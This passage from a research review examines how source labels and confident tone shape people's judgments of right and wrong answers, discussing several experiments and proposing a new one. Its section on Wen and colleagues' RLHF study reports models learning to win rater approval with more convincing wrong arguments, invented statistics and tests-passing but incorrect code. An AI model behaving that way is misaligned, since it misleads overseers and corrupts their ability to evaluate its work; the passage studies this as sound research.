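| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 3.69 |

The human label reduced the gap between ratings of sound and fallacious comments by about 70%, almost entirely by raising ratings of the fallacious ones (p < .001). Ratings of sound comments did not differ significantly under any label, although they averaged below 4 on a 5-point scale and so had room to rise. If the label had only made raters more lenient, both ratings would have risen. The label therefore seems to have made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad. The average over all 32 comments rose from 3.14 to 3.56, which alone would have looked like an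 ordinary preference for human writing.

One explanation is that raters treat a comment as sound until they find something wrong with it. A rater who stops looking will miss fallacies but still rate sound comments correctly. Consistent with this, participants who saw either of the two reassuring labels spent about three minutes less evaluating the comments than the others (p < .01), or roughly six seconds less per comment. But the researchers did not vary the time people spent, so they can't show that spending less time caused participants to miss fallacies.

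The human label's effect on fallacious comments, 0.95 points, is about three times the overall label effect in the breakup-advice experiment, which also used a 5-point scale. The set-up may have made the effect larger, because participants read the same label repeatedly and half of the comments were fallacious, far more than people would normally see. The effect persisted among the 415 participants who correctly recalled their label, so confusion about the labels does not explain it. A result this large from one sentence of text needs to be replicated.

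Participants in all five groups were about equally confident when judging fallacious comments (averages ranged from 3.79 to 3.90), although their accuracy differed greatly. The unlabelled group was slightly less confident about fallacious comments than about sound ones (3.82 against 3.93, p < .001), while none of the labelled groups showed a significant difference. The researchers suggest that labels may inflate confidence, but the evidence is weak because the gap in confidence between fallacious and sound comments did not vary significantly between groups.

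#### What the unlabelled group shows

The human label made readers less critical of fallacious comments, while the AI label made little difference. Readers with no label rated these comments about as low as readers with the AI label did (2.40 against 2.53, p = .518), and they trusted the commenter about as little. Without the unlabelled group, the experiment would have seemed to show that an AI label makes readers more critical.

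Readers may now tend to suspect AI when nobody tells them the source, or they may read any anonymous comment critically until something reassures them. Either would explain this result, and both also fit the results for the two mixed labels. Participants understood "human with AI assistance" as human ideas that AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" as AI ideas that a person had checked. Only "human with AI assistance" shrank the gap, so believing that a person had done the thinking seems to have reassured people. That label was also the only true one in the experiment, so an honest disclosure can make readers less careful.

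The researchers also gave the comments and labels to three language models. Depending on the label, the gap between ratings of sound and fallacious comments was 0.65 to 0.80 for GPT-5.2, 1.17 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap did not vary significantly with the label for any model. People who saw no label rated the two kinds of comment further apart than any model did, while people who saw the human label rated them closer together than any model did.

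The researchers call the models largely source-agnostic, which is fair for telling sound comments from fallacious ones but slightly generous for the ratings themselves. The labels had a significant overall effect on the models' ratings (p < .001), although no single pair of labels differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.2, for instance, rated sound comments 0.27 points lower under the AI label than under the human one, and fallacious comments 0.25 points lower. Both shifts are small, and the gap between sound and fallacious comments barely changed. In Haverals and Martin's literary experiment, AI judges shifted more than people did, but they were choosing between two passages with opposite labels, one of which named a famous author.

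### True and false health posts

An experiment in China found that an AI label made people worse at telling true posts from false ones. In spring 2024, 433 people each rated the credibility of eight posts written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. GPT-4 had written all of them from articles on an official fact-checking site. Four gave correct advice and four repeated rumours that the articles had debunked, with each set split evenly between food safety and disease prevention. The survey software randomly chose which posts each participant saw with a red notice saying that the text was AI-generated.

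The researchers expected the notice to lower belief in the false posts and raise belief in the true ones, but it did the reverse. They reported a regression, not the average ratings, but the averages can be worked out from its coefficients. The model's reference point is a true post with the notice. Compared with that, a true post without the notice scored 0.209 higher and a false post with it scored 0.087 higher. For a false post without the notice, all three coefficients apply:

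$$0.209 + 0.087 - 0.922 = -0.626$$

The regression also included the topics and demographic groups as numbers, but the researchers didn't report how they numbered them. The table is based on the assumption that they counted from 1 in the order listed. A different numbering would raise or lower all four cells by the same amount.

| Post | No notice | AI notice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.84 | 3.63 | −0.21 |
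| False | 3.00 | 3.71 | +0.71 |
| Gap | 0.84 | −0.09 | |

Without the notice, people found true posts more credible than false ones. With it, they found false posts slightly more credible, though the difference fell just short of significance (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.174). The reported standard errors imply that ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 after adjusting for how lenient or severe each rater was. Dividing the gaps by that figure gives a $d'$ of about 0.9 without the notice and −0.1 with it. The notice also raised the average rating of all posts by about 0.25 points, so a researcher looking only at averages would have concluded that it helped.

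#### Did the ratings just move towards the middle?

A notice that only made people unsure could have produced the same pattern. Unsure raters tend to choose the middle of a scale, which would pull high ratings down and low ratings up. This is a real concern because of how the researchers chose their posts. They had 50 people rate 16 drafts, then kept only true posts that scored above 3.5 and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so both groups had room to move towards the midpoint of 3.

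The recovered averages don't support this explanation. In the main experiment, false posts without the notice already averaged about 3, so a pull towards the midpoint would have left them there. With the notice, they averaged about 3.7. Under any ordinary numbering of the topics and groups, true and false labelled posts both averaged between about 3.5 and 4.1, so their ratings converged well above the midpoint. It looks as if many people gave their general opinion of AI-generated health posts and paid little attention to the particular post.

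The false posts may have scored higher than in the pretest partly because drafts that score very low in a small pretest often do so by chance and score higher the next time. This would affect copies with and without the notice equally, so it can't explain the notice's effect.

The results by attitude to AI support the same conclusion as the averages. For false posts about food, the notice raised credibility by 1.42 points among people with more favourable attitudes to AI and by 0.69 among people with more negative ones. For true posts about food, it lowered credibility by 0.19 points in the first group and 0.44 in the second. Negative attitudes therefore went with lower ratings of labelled posts, true or false. If the notice had only made people unsure, there would be no obvious reason for their opinion of AI to matter in this way.

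Most of the increase in the credibility of false posts came from two posts about food. At an average level of negative attitudes, the notice raised the credibility of false food posts by 1.05 points. The overall rise was 0.71, which implies a rise of about 0.37 for the false posts about disease prevention. The same calculation reproduces the overall fall for true posts (0.31 for food and 0.10 for disease prevention average 0.21), so it is probably sound. The researchers found no significant effect of individual posts on the ratings (p = .246), but they acknowledge that the test had little power with only eight posts.

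### Why the two experiments disagree

In both experiments, one label made raters worse at telling good texts from bad, mainly by raising their ratings of the bad ones. In one experiment this was the human label, under which fallacious comments gained 0.95 points and good comments lost 0.10. In the other it was the AI notice, under which false posts gained 0.71 points and good posts lost 0.21.

The Chinese experiment had no human label, so it can't show whether one would have made readers less careful there too. Both experiments compared an AI label with no label, and the AI label narrowed the gap by 0.19 points in the American experiment and 0.92 in the Chinese one.

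The unlabelled conditions also differed between the two experiments. The American control group never saw a label. The Chinese participants saw posts with and without the notice in the same session, and some probably took a missing notice as a sign that a person had written the post. If so, the Chinese experiment was closer to a comparison of AI and human labels, and the two experiments contradict each other more sharply than their designs suggest. The American participants did worst when they believed that a person had written the text, while the Chinese participants may have done best when they believed this.

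The tasks also differed. American participants had just read an introduction to fallacies and rated reasoning they could check on the page. Chinese participants rated how reliable a claim about food or eye disease was, and most could not check it. Readers who cannot check a claim have to rely on its tone, its plausibility and what the label suggests about its author, which may explain why the AI label had a much larger effect on the health posts.

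The paper on the Chinese experiment suggests that public opinion of AI is more favourable in China than in Western countries. The link with attitudes in its sample is consistent with this, but the experiment collected no data in another country. The experiments also took place almost two years apart, in March to May 2024 and January 2026, and opinions of AI may have changed in between. Separating these explanations would require showing the same posts, labelled as human, labelled as AI or unlabelled, to different groups in both countries.

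### Medical answers of low accuracy

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to medical answers of varying accuracy. The researchers collected 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each model answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers then picked 30 doctors' replies, 30 high-accuracy model answers and 30 low-accuracy ones, and recruited about 100 people for each of three experiments.

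In the second experiment, participants did not know the source of the answers. They rated high-accuracy model answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than doctors' replies, and low-accuracy ones as about the same as doctors' replies. They also said they would follow the low-accuracy advice, some of which was potentially harmful, or would seek medical attention they did not need. The low-accuracy answers were as easy to understand as the accurate ones (4.56 and 4.53 out of 5 in the first experiment), and both were easier than the doctors' replies (4.32). The clear writing and the confident tone of many model answers may have made the errors harder to notice.

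An answer counted as low-accuracy if most of the physicians marked it "maybe" or worse, so three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough. Some of these answers were probably incomplete or debatable rather than wrong, and participants who found them reasonable were not necessarily making a mistake.

In the third experiment, participants trusted high-accuracy model answers more when they believed a doctor had given them. This increase alone can't show whether the label changed how well people could tell good advice from bad. The label would help them do so if it raised trust only in accurate answers, but if it raised trust in low-accuracy answers equally, it would only lead them to accept more bad advice along with the good.

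### Rating an answer and acting on it

Shekar and colleagues asked people what they would do, but people don't always act on their ratings. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) describes over-reliance as behaviour that results from too much trust, but notes that reliance has other causes, such as wanting to save time. Someone may have a low opinion of an answer and still use it because checking it would take an hour.

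Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, measured ratings and behaviour in the same experiment. They showed chest X-rays from eight cases to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading X-rays. Each case came with written diagnostic advice, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Participants rated the quality of the advice and then gave their own diagnosis.

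Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher when they believed it came from a radiologist (p = .001), about half the 1.00-point difference between their ratings of accurate and inaccurate advice. The label did not significantly change that difference (p = .37), so it seems to have shifted the radiologists' criterion, meaning how harshly they rated, rather than their ability to tell which advice was wrong. For the other physicians, the label made no significant difference to ratings (p = .165). They were also worse at telling accurate from inaccurate advice, rating inaccurate advice only 0.40 points lower.

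The radiologists' low opinion of AI advice did not detectably change their diagnoses. Whichever label they saw, both groups diagnosed more cases correctly with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, by about 40% for radiologists and 38% for the other physicians. In the two cases with wrong advice, 28% of radiologists got both diagnoses wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Some of this variation is luck, because each person saw only two such cases.

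The labels may still have affected diagnoses. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a roughly twofold difference between the labels in the odds of a correct diagnosis, and for the less specialised physicians the difference came fairly close to significance (p = .081). Gaube and colleagues suggest several reasons why the labels changed ratings without clearly changing diagnoses. For example, the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or the ratings may not have reflected what the physicians really thought.

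Every physician received advice on every case, so the experiment also can't show how much of the difference came from good advice helping and how much from bad advice misleading. Some physicians might have made the same mistakes without advice, especially on hard cases. Asking for their answers before showing them the advice would show which mistakes they make alone. Researchers have proposed this step to reduce over-reliance, because it gives people an answer of their own to compare with the advice. It is also closer to ordinary practice, since physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague.

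*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used the same materials but only correct advice, found the opposite pattern. The label hardly affected quality ratings, but physicians made more correct diagnoses when they believed the advice came from an AI. The researchers suggest that participants in the earlier study may have rated AI advice lower because some of it was wrong, and people tend to forgive an AI's mistakes less readily than a person's.

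The higher accuracy in the follow-up may not mean that the AI label improved anyone's judgment. All the advice in the follow-up was correct, so anyone who followed it more often, even carelessly, would score better. The study could measure how often physicians followed correct advice (hits) but not how often they would follow wrong advice (false positives). A label that made physicians follow AI advice more readily could look beneficial in this study but cause harm in a hospital where the system is sometimes wrong.

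Research outside medicine also finds that following advice can raise or lower accuracy. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, describes work by Wharton School researchers in which people tended to adopt AI answers without much thought. Their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell considerably when it was wrong. Irlenbusch's *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, finds that people sometimes ignore useful AI because it is opaque or because they distrust the institution behind it, and at other times rely too much on deficient systems, so a general tendency to like or dislike AI can't explain both errors.

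#### Following advice against one's own judgment

Over-reliance is harder to define when nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023) described a way to study it with a game played for money. One player either keeps a sum or sends all of it to a partner, in which case it triples. The partner then keeps everything or returns half. A player who sends 1 dollar gets back 1.50 if the partner shares and nothing otherwise, so sending earns more than keeping on average only if the partner shares more than two thirds of the time.

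In one round, the first player gets advice based on the partner's past decisions, with a label saying it comes from an expert or an AI. The researchers count advice as counterintuitive if it goes against what the player says they would have done, or against what most players in a group without advice actually do. A player who follows such advice without any evidence that it is reliable is trusting it over their own judgment.

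*Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports a paid interactive experiment on the same question. According to a summary of the results, people over-relied on AI advice in uncertain situations, even when it contradicted the available information or their own assessment, and this often harmed both them and third parties. Because the experiment measured what people did with money at stake, it is stronger evidence of reliance than ratings are.

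It is weaker evidence about whether players can tell good advice from bad. In a game like the one Schreck and colleagues described, the partner's choice is uncertain until it happens, so sensible advice can still turn out badly. Following advice against one's own judgment is not always a mistake either, because the adviser may have noticed something in the partner's history that the player missed. To measure how well players tell good advice from bad, an experimenter would need to know how good each piece of advice was when the player received it, and compare how often players followed good and bad advice.

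## Confident wrong answers

A wrong answer is hardest to catch when it sounds as if its author knew the subject. It may state its claim without hedging, read smoothly, and include figures and reasons. Raters can disregard these features if they check the claim, but paid raters and casual users often have little time to check. They then judge partly by tone, fluency and detail, which a language model can produce whether or not the answer is right.

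A person's tone is some guide to whether they are right, because people tend to know when they might be wrong. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) had people and models answer questions and estimate how often they were right. People put their accuracy at 70%, overestimating it by only 4 points on average, and every model was more confident than they were. As certainty fell, people's bias shrank but the models' overconfidence grew. The models included GPT-4o and o1, which are now old. But *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier studies of wording, where models hedged little and reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

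### Preference training and convincing errors

If raters reward a confident tone, training on their judgments could teach a model to sound right without being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that this happens. In the study, people judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

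In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues had dropped candidates who did badly in a training phase, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model's arguments.

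The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice. Without labels, any difference in the judgments comes from the text itself. Wen and colleagues don't report asking evaluators to guess the version, so it is unclear whether anyone noticed two styles of answer.

For question answering, the researchers trained the model in separate runs against two reward models, a task-specific one that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

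After RLHF, evaluators approved more outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The table gives the evaluators' error rate and false-positive rate.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgments, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after | Change in approvals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 |
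| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 |

The paper's abstract says the false positive rate rose by 24.1% for questions and 18.3% for programs, but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, both rates rose by about 60%. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

These figures also show whether evaluators had only become more lenient. Approving a wrong output adds to both approvals and wrong judgments, whereas approving a right one adds to approvals and reduces wrong judgments. Let $\Delta A$ be the change in approvals and $\Delta E$ the change in wrong judgments, each as a share of all outputs. If the share of correct outputs stays the same, then

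$$\Delta(\text{wrong and approved}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta A + \Delta E), \qquad \Delta(\text{right and approved}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta A - \Delta E)$$

For programs, approvals of wrong outputs rose by about 14.4 points, while approvals of right outputs barely changed (−0.1). For questions, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points with the task-specific reward and 8.4 with the general one, while approvals of right answers changed by −4.8 and +1.0. Nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. Greater leniency would normally have raised approvals of right outputs too, so the evaluators had become worse at telling right from wrong.

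Evaluators put as much effort into checking the model's work after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on questions for both versions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Their comments suggest that changes in the text misled them. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which exposed the error. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more plausible. Its wrong programs were harder to read but could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, whereas a wrong program from the earlier version passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

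Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. Those models became more accurate, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it did under the imperfect rewards.

### The re-examination of the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work. When they reran the question-answering training, each resulting model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They found that the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens before the model read it. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story.

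A model that can't work out the answer can only raise its reward by arguing more persuasively. A reward model without access to the story can't penalise a false argument, however carefully people judged its training examples.

Chandna and colleagues fixed one setting, question answering with the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to 50% while the reward rose.

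Chandna and colleagues then went back to the shortened stories but kept the new model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They attribute that pattern entirely to the missing information, which this check doesn't quite support. The information was missing again, so the choice of model or the reasoning step must also have contributed. It is safer to conclude that the original result was fragile and that access to the story made a large difference to accuracy.

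They also did not repeat the human evaluation, so the false-positive rate for the repaired model is unknown. It gives fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones could be just as convincing. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They did not repair that task, so the rise from 31.3% to 45.7% has not been retested.

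Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. Wen's team still describes the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accepts that where to draw the line is debatable. Their defence is partly reasonable, since raters often judge answers they can't fully check. But their own evaluators could see the passage and the reward model couldn't, so the training set-up was more restrictive than the human task it was meant to imitate.

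Chandna and colleagues dispute less than the title of their re-examination suggests. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in deployed products trained on users' feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how often misleading behaviour arises in standard RLHF on paid raters' judgments. Their criticism also doesn't change the human results for those particular texts. Paid, screened evaluators accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, whatever went wrong in the training that produced them.

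### Experiments that change how certain an answer sounds

RLHF changed the arguments and programs in many ways at once, so those results can't isolate the effect of a confident tone. Other researchers have varied the tone directly.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained a factual error, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent under three minutes reading two responses and checking them for several kinds of error. The researchers carefully annotated 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

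| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error | Faulty responses that crowdworkers missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column is a lower bound on the false-positive rate because it assumes that every error the crowdworkers marked was real. It is approximate because the researchers checked fewer responses than the crowdworkers did. As responses became more assertive, they contained more errors, but the crowdworkers marked fewer.

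The instructions changed more than tone, though. Cautious responses were shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. More of them were also refusals (24% against 3.5%), which the table leaves out. The researchers judged outputs from their own experiment, which they concede is not strictly unbiased.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that a rater's first impression of a response influences their judgment of every kind of error. They got the idea from an attention check that sometimes paired a response with the wrong request. Raters rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the facts had not changed. More assertive responses also received higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive. For a given quality score, responses from Llama 2, which was trained with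 RLHF, were more assertive than those from Cohere's Command. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the two models differ in more than their training on preferences.

#### Wording, length and telling right from wrong

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, isolated the effect of wording more cleanly. Each of their 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some participants read the model's ordinary explanations. Others read versions that expressed low, medium or high certainty in a long explanation, a short explanation or a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the bare statements had 9.

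Participants' confidence closely followed the wording at every length, including in bare statements, which contained no reasoning to judge. Longer explanations also raised participants' confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. This figure, called the AUC, averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the data were about four times likelier if the two did not differ. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind $d'$,

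$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

For ordinary explanations, the AUC was about 0.59, which gives a $d'$ of roughly 0.3. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, reached 0.75 to 0.78, a $d'$ of about 1. These probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but the ordinary explanations conveyed little of it.

The researchers then kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. This was a reanalysis, and people who repeatedly see well-matched wording might learn to rely on it more. The questions were also hard and covered the models' whole range of confidence. Only 50–63% of the models' answers were right, so participants saw more errors than they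 would in ordinary use.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. The engine hedged some of its answers at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right. First-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but…") lowered people's confidence in the system, made them agree with it less often and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but…") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

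Random hedges improved people's accuracy, possibly because they prompted people to look more closely at the answers, which came with links they could follow. An exploratory analysis found that people relied less on wrong answers in particular, though they still relied on some. A general drop in agreement could also explain part of the gain. On a yes-or-no question, disagreeing more often with every answer makes people less accurate when the answer is right and more accurate when it is wrong, so general distrust raises overall accuracy only if more than half of the answers are wrong.

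#### What an explanation adds

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, varied whether answers came with an explanation and with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. When the model was wrong, participants were most accurate if the answer had sources but no explanation. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. If preference training removes such contradictions, as it seems to have done in Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters lose one of the few signs of error they can notice without checking elsewhere. Participants also said that an answer seemed more credible just because it had sources, so links could reassure people who never open them.

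*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people received AI advice that was usually wrong. They almost stopped answering "I don't know", chose wrong answers more often and reported more confidence. When nothing was at stake, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people think they know enough to respond. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly because they did not vary how fluent the advice was.

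An AI's stated certainty can also affect people's confidence in their decisions more than the correctness of its advice does. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident when the AI's certainty was high and when its advice was correct. Certainty accounted for 12% of the variation not explained by other factors, and correctness for 3%. Both effects were small in absolute terms. High certainty raised average confidence by 0.19 to 0.36 points on a 7-point scale across the three groups.

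### How a label and a confident tone could combine

None of these experiments compared raters who were told that a wrong answer came from a trusted source with raters who were told it came from a distrusted one. Labels and tone each affect judgments, but their combined effect on the false-positive rate depends on how raters use them.

The simplest possibility is that the effects of a trusted label and a confident tone add. Each makes an answer seem somewhat more likely to be right, regardless of the other. The false-positive rate would then be highest when both are present, and raters would also accept more right answers.

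The checking account starts from the idea that raters look for errors only if they have a reason to. A trusted label removes the reason, so tone decides more of the judgments. Let $s$ be the chance that a rater checks an answer and the check settles the matter, and let $t$ be the chance that an unchecked answer passes on its tone. The false-positive rate $F$ and the hit rate $H$ are then

$$F = (1-s)\,t, \qquad H = s + (1-s)\,t, \qquad H - F = s$$

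The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers depends only on how much raters check, $s$. A trusted label lowers $s$ and narrows the gap. A confident tone raises $t$, which inflates ratings of wrong answers most when $s$ is low.

According to the discounting account, raters ignore a confident tone when they distrust the source label. A confident tone would then raise the false-positive rate only under the trusted label. Because these raters discount tone without checking whether the answer is correct, they would also become stricter with confident right answers.

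The table uses invented numbers to show what each account could predict. Each cell gives the share of wrong answers accepted, then the share of right answers accepted.

| Label | Tone | Effects add | Trust reduces checking | Distrust discounts tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusted | Hedged | 20% / 56% | 24% / 84% | 20% / 56% |
| Distrusted | Confident | 37% / 75% | 36% / 96% | 20% / 56% |
| Trusted | Hedged | 37% / 75% | 48% / 68% | 37% / 75% |
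| Trusted | Confident | 56% / 88% | 72% / 92% | 56% / 88% |

In both the checking and discounting columns, a confident tone raises false positives much more under the trusted label than under the distrusted one, so an experiment using only wrong answers would struggle to tell the two accounts apart. Including right answers separates them, because distrust widens the gap between right and wrong answers if it makes people check, but not if it only makes them discount.

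#### What the evidence fits

The checking explanation best fits the fallacy experiment, in which the human label raised ratings only for fallacious comments and readers spent less time when they saw it. The experiment did not vary tone, so it supports only the part of the explanation about labels. The Chinese health posts are harder to explain this way, because the AI notice raised belief in false posts and slightly lowered belief in true ones. Less checking could explain these results only if readers trusted the notice and would otherwise have looked more closely, but most readers had no way to check the claims.

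Steyvers and colleagues' results fit the additive account in one respect, because wording that expressed certainty raised confidence for every model and question type. But the study used no source labels, so the results are also compatible with the other two accounts.

There is little evidence for discounting. The nearest test is *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), which showed 373 people personal statements, half of them deceptive, with verdicts from a fictitious lie detector. The detector was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and each verdict had a score from −50 (very confident it was a lie) to 50 (very confident it was true). The researchers expected people to follow confident verdicts from the accurate detector and to ignore the confidence of the weak one. People did follow the accurate detector more, but they departed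 further from its verdicts as its confidence rose, especially when it judged a statement to be a lie.

Distrust of a confident machine is only one possible explanation for this pattern. Calling someone a liar has social consequences, and participants overrated their own ability to spot lies. The scale may also have produced part of the pattern. If people answered on the same −50 to 50 slider, someone who always stayed near the middle would be furthest from the most confident verdicts even if confidence had no effect on them. That can't fully explain why participants resisted accusations more than verdicts of truthfulness. The experiment also presented confidence as a number, not a tone of voice. The detector described as better was in fact better, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the description from that of actual accuracy.

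### An experiment with eight cells

No published experiment seems to cross source label, expressed confidence and correctness for model-written answers. Such an experiment would need two versions of each factor, giving eight conditions.

The researchers would start with questions that have a settled answer a rater could check in a few minutes. For each question they would write a right and a wrong answer, each in a confident and a hedged version with the same claims and about the same length. A separate group would rate how certain each version sounds and check that the two versions make the same claims. Without this step, the hedged answers might contain less information, as the cautious responses did in Hosking and colleagues' study.

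Each rater would see one label throughout, such as a top-ranked model or an older, weaker one. Descriptions like these changed people's impressions of a chatbot before they used it, though it is less clear how much of the change lasted. Raters would see both right and wrong answers, in a mixture of tones, and each question only once. They would say whether each answer was correct, and the software would record how long they took and which links they opened. A further group with no label would show whether any difference between the labels came from trust in the stronger model or distrust of the weaker one.

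The analysis could then estimate how each factor changes the chance of accepting an answer:

$$z(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 L + \beta_3 C + \beta_4 LC + \beta_5 LR + \beta_6 CR + \beta_7 LCR$$

Here $P$ is the chance a rater accepts the answer, $R$ is 1 if it is right, $L$ is 1 if the label is the trusted one, and $C$ is 1 if the tone is confident. If the effects add, $\beta_4$ and $\beta_5$ should both be near zero. Discounting predicts a positive $\beta_4$ and a $\beta_5$ near zero. The checking explanation predicts a clearly negative $\beta_5$, because trust makes raters worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also predicts that raters spend less time and open fewer links under the trusted label.

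The experiment would have to be fairly large. In the checking column of the table, a confident tone raises the false-positive rate by 12 points under the distrusted label and by 24 under the trusted one. Detecting the difference between these two increases with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 470 judgments per cell. That is roughly 3,800 in all, or 235 raters judging 16 answers each. The real number would be higher because judgments by the same rater or about the same question are not independent.

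The researchers would also have to make sure that raters distrusted the weaker model. A one-sentence description may not be enough, so raters could first watch the model make confident mistakes. This stage could follow the design of *Learning to Trust* (2026), in which participants saw an AI's reported confidence over many trials and judged whether it was correct. For one group, the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence. Raters with this experience would have a reason to discount a confident tone. Comparing them with raters who had only read the description would show whether reading can make raters as cautious as experience does. Running both versions with and without a three-minute limit would show how much the results depend on raters having time to check.

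## When it is reasonable to let the label count

Raters who accept more answers under a trusted label are not necessarily making a mistake. If a top-ranked model really is right more often than an older one, its answers are more likely to be correct, and a rater with no time to check has some reason to go by the name. Researchers nevertheless tend to call label effects biases. The argument for that view is short:

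1. The text is the same under both labels.
2. The question put to the rater is about the text.
3. So the rating should not change with the label.

### Objections to each step

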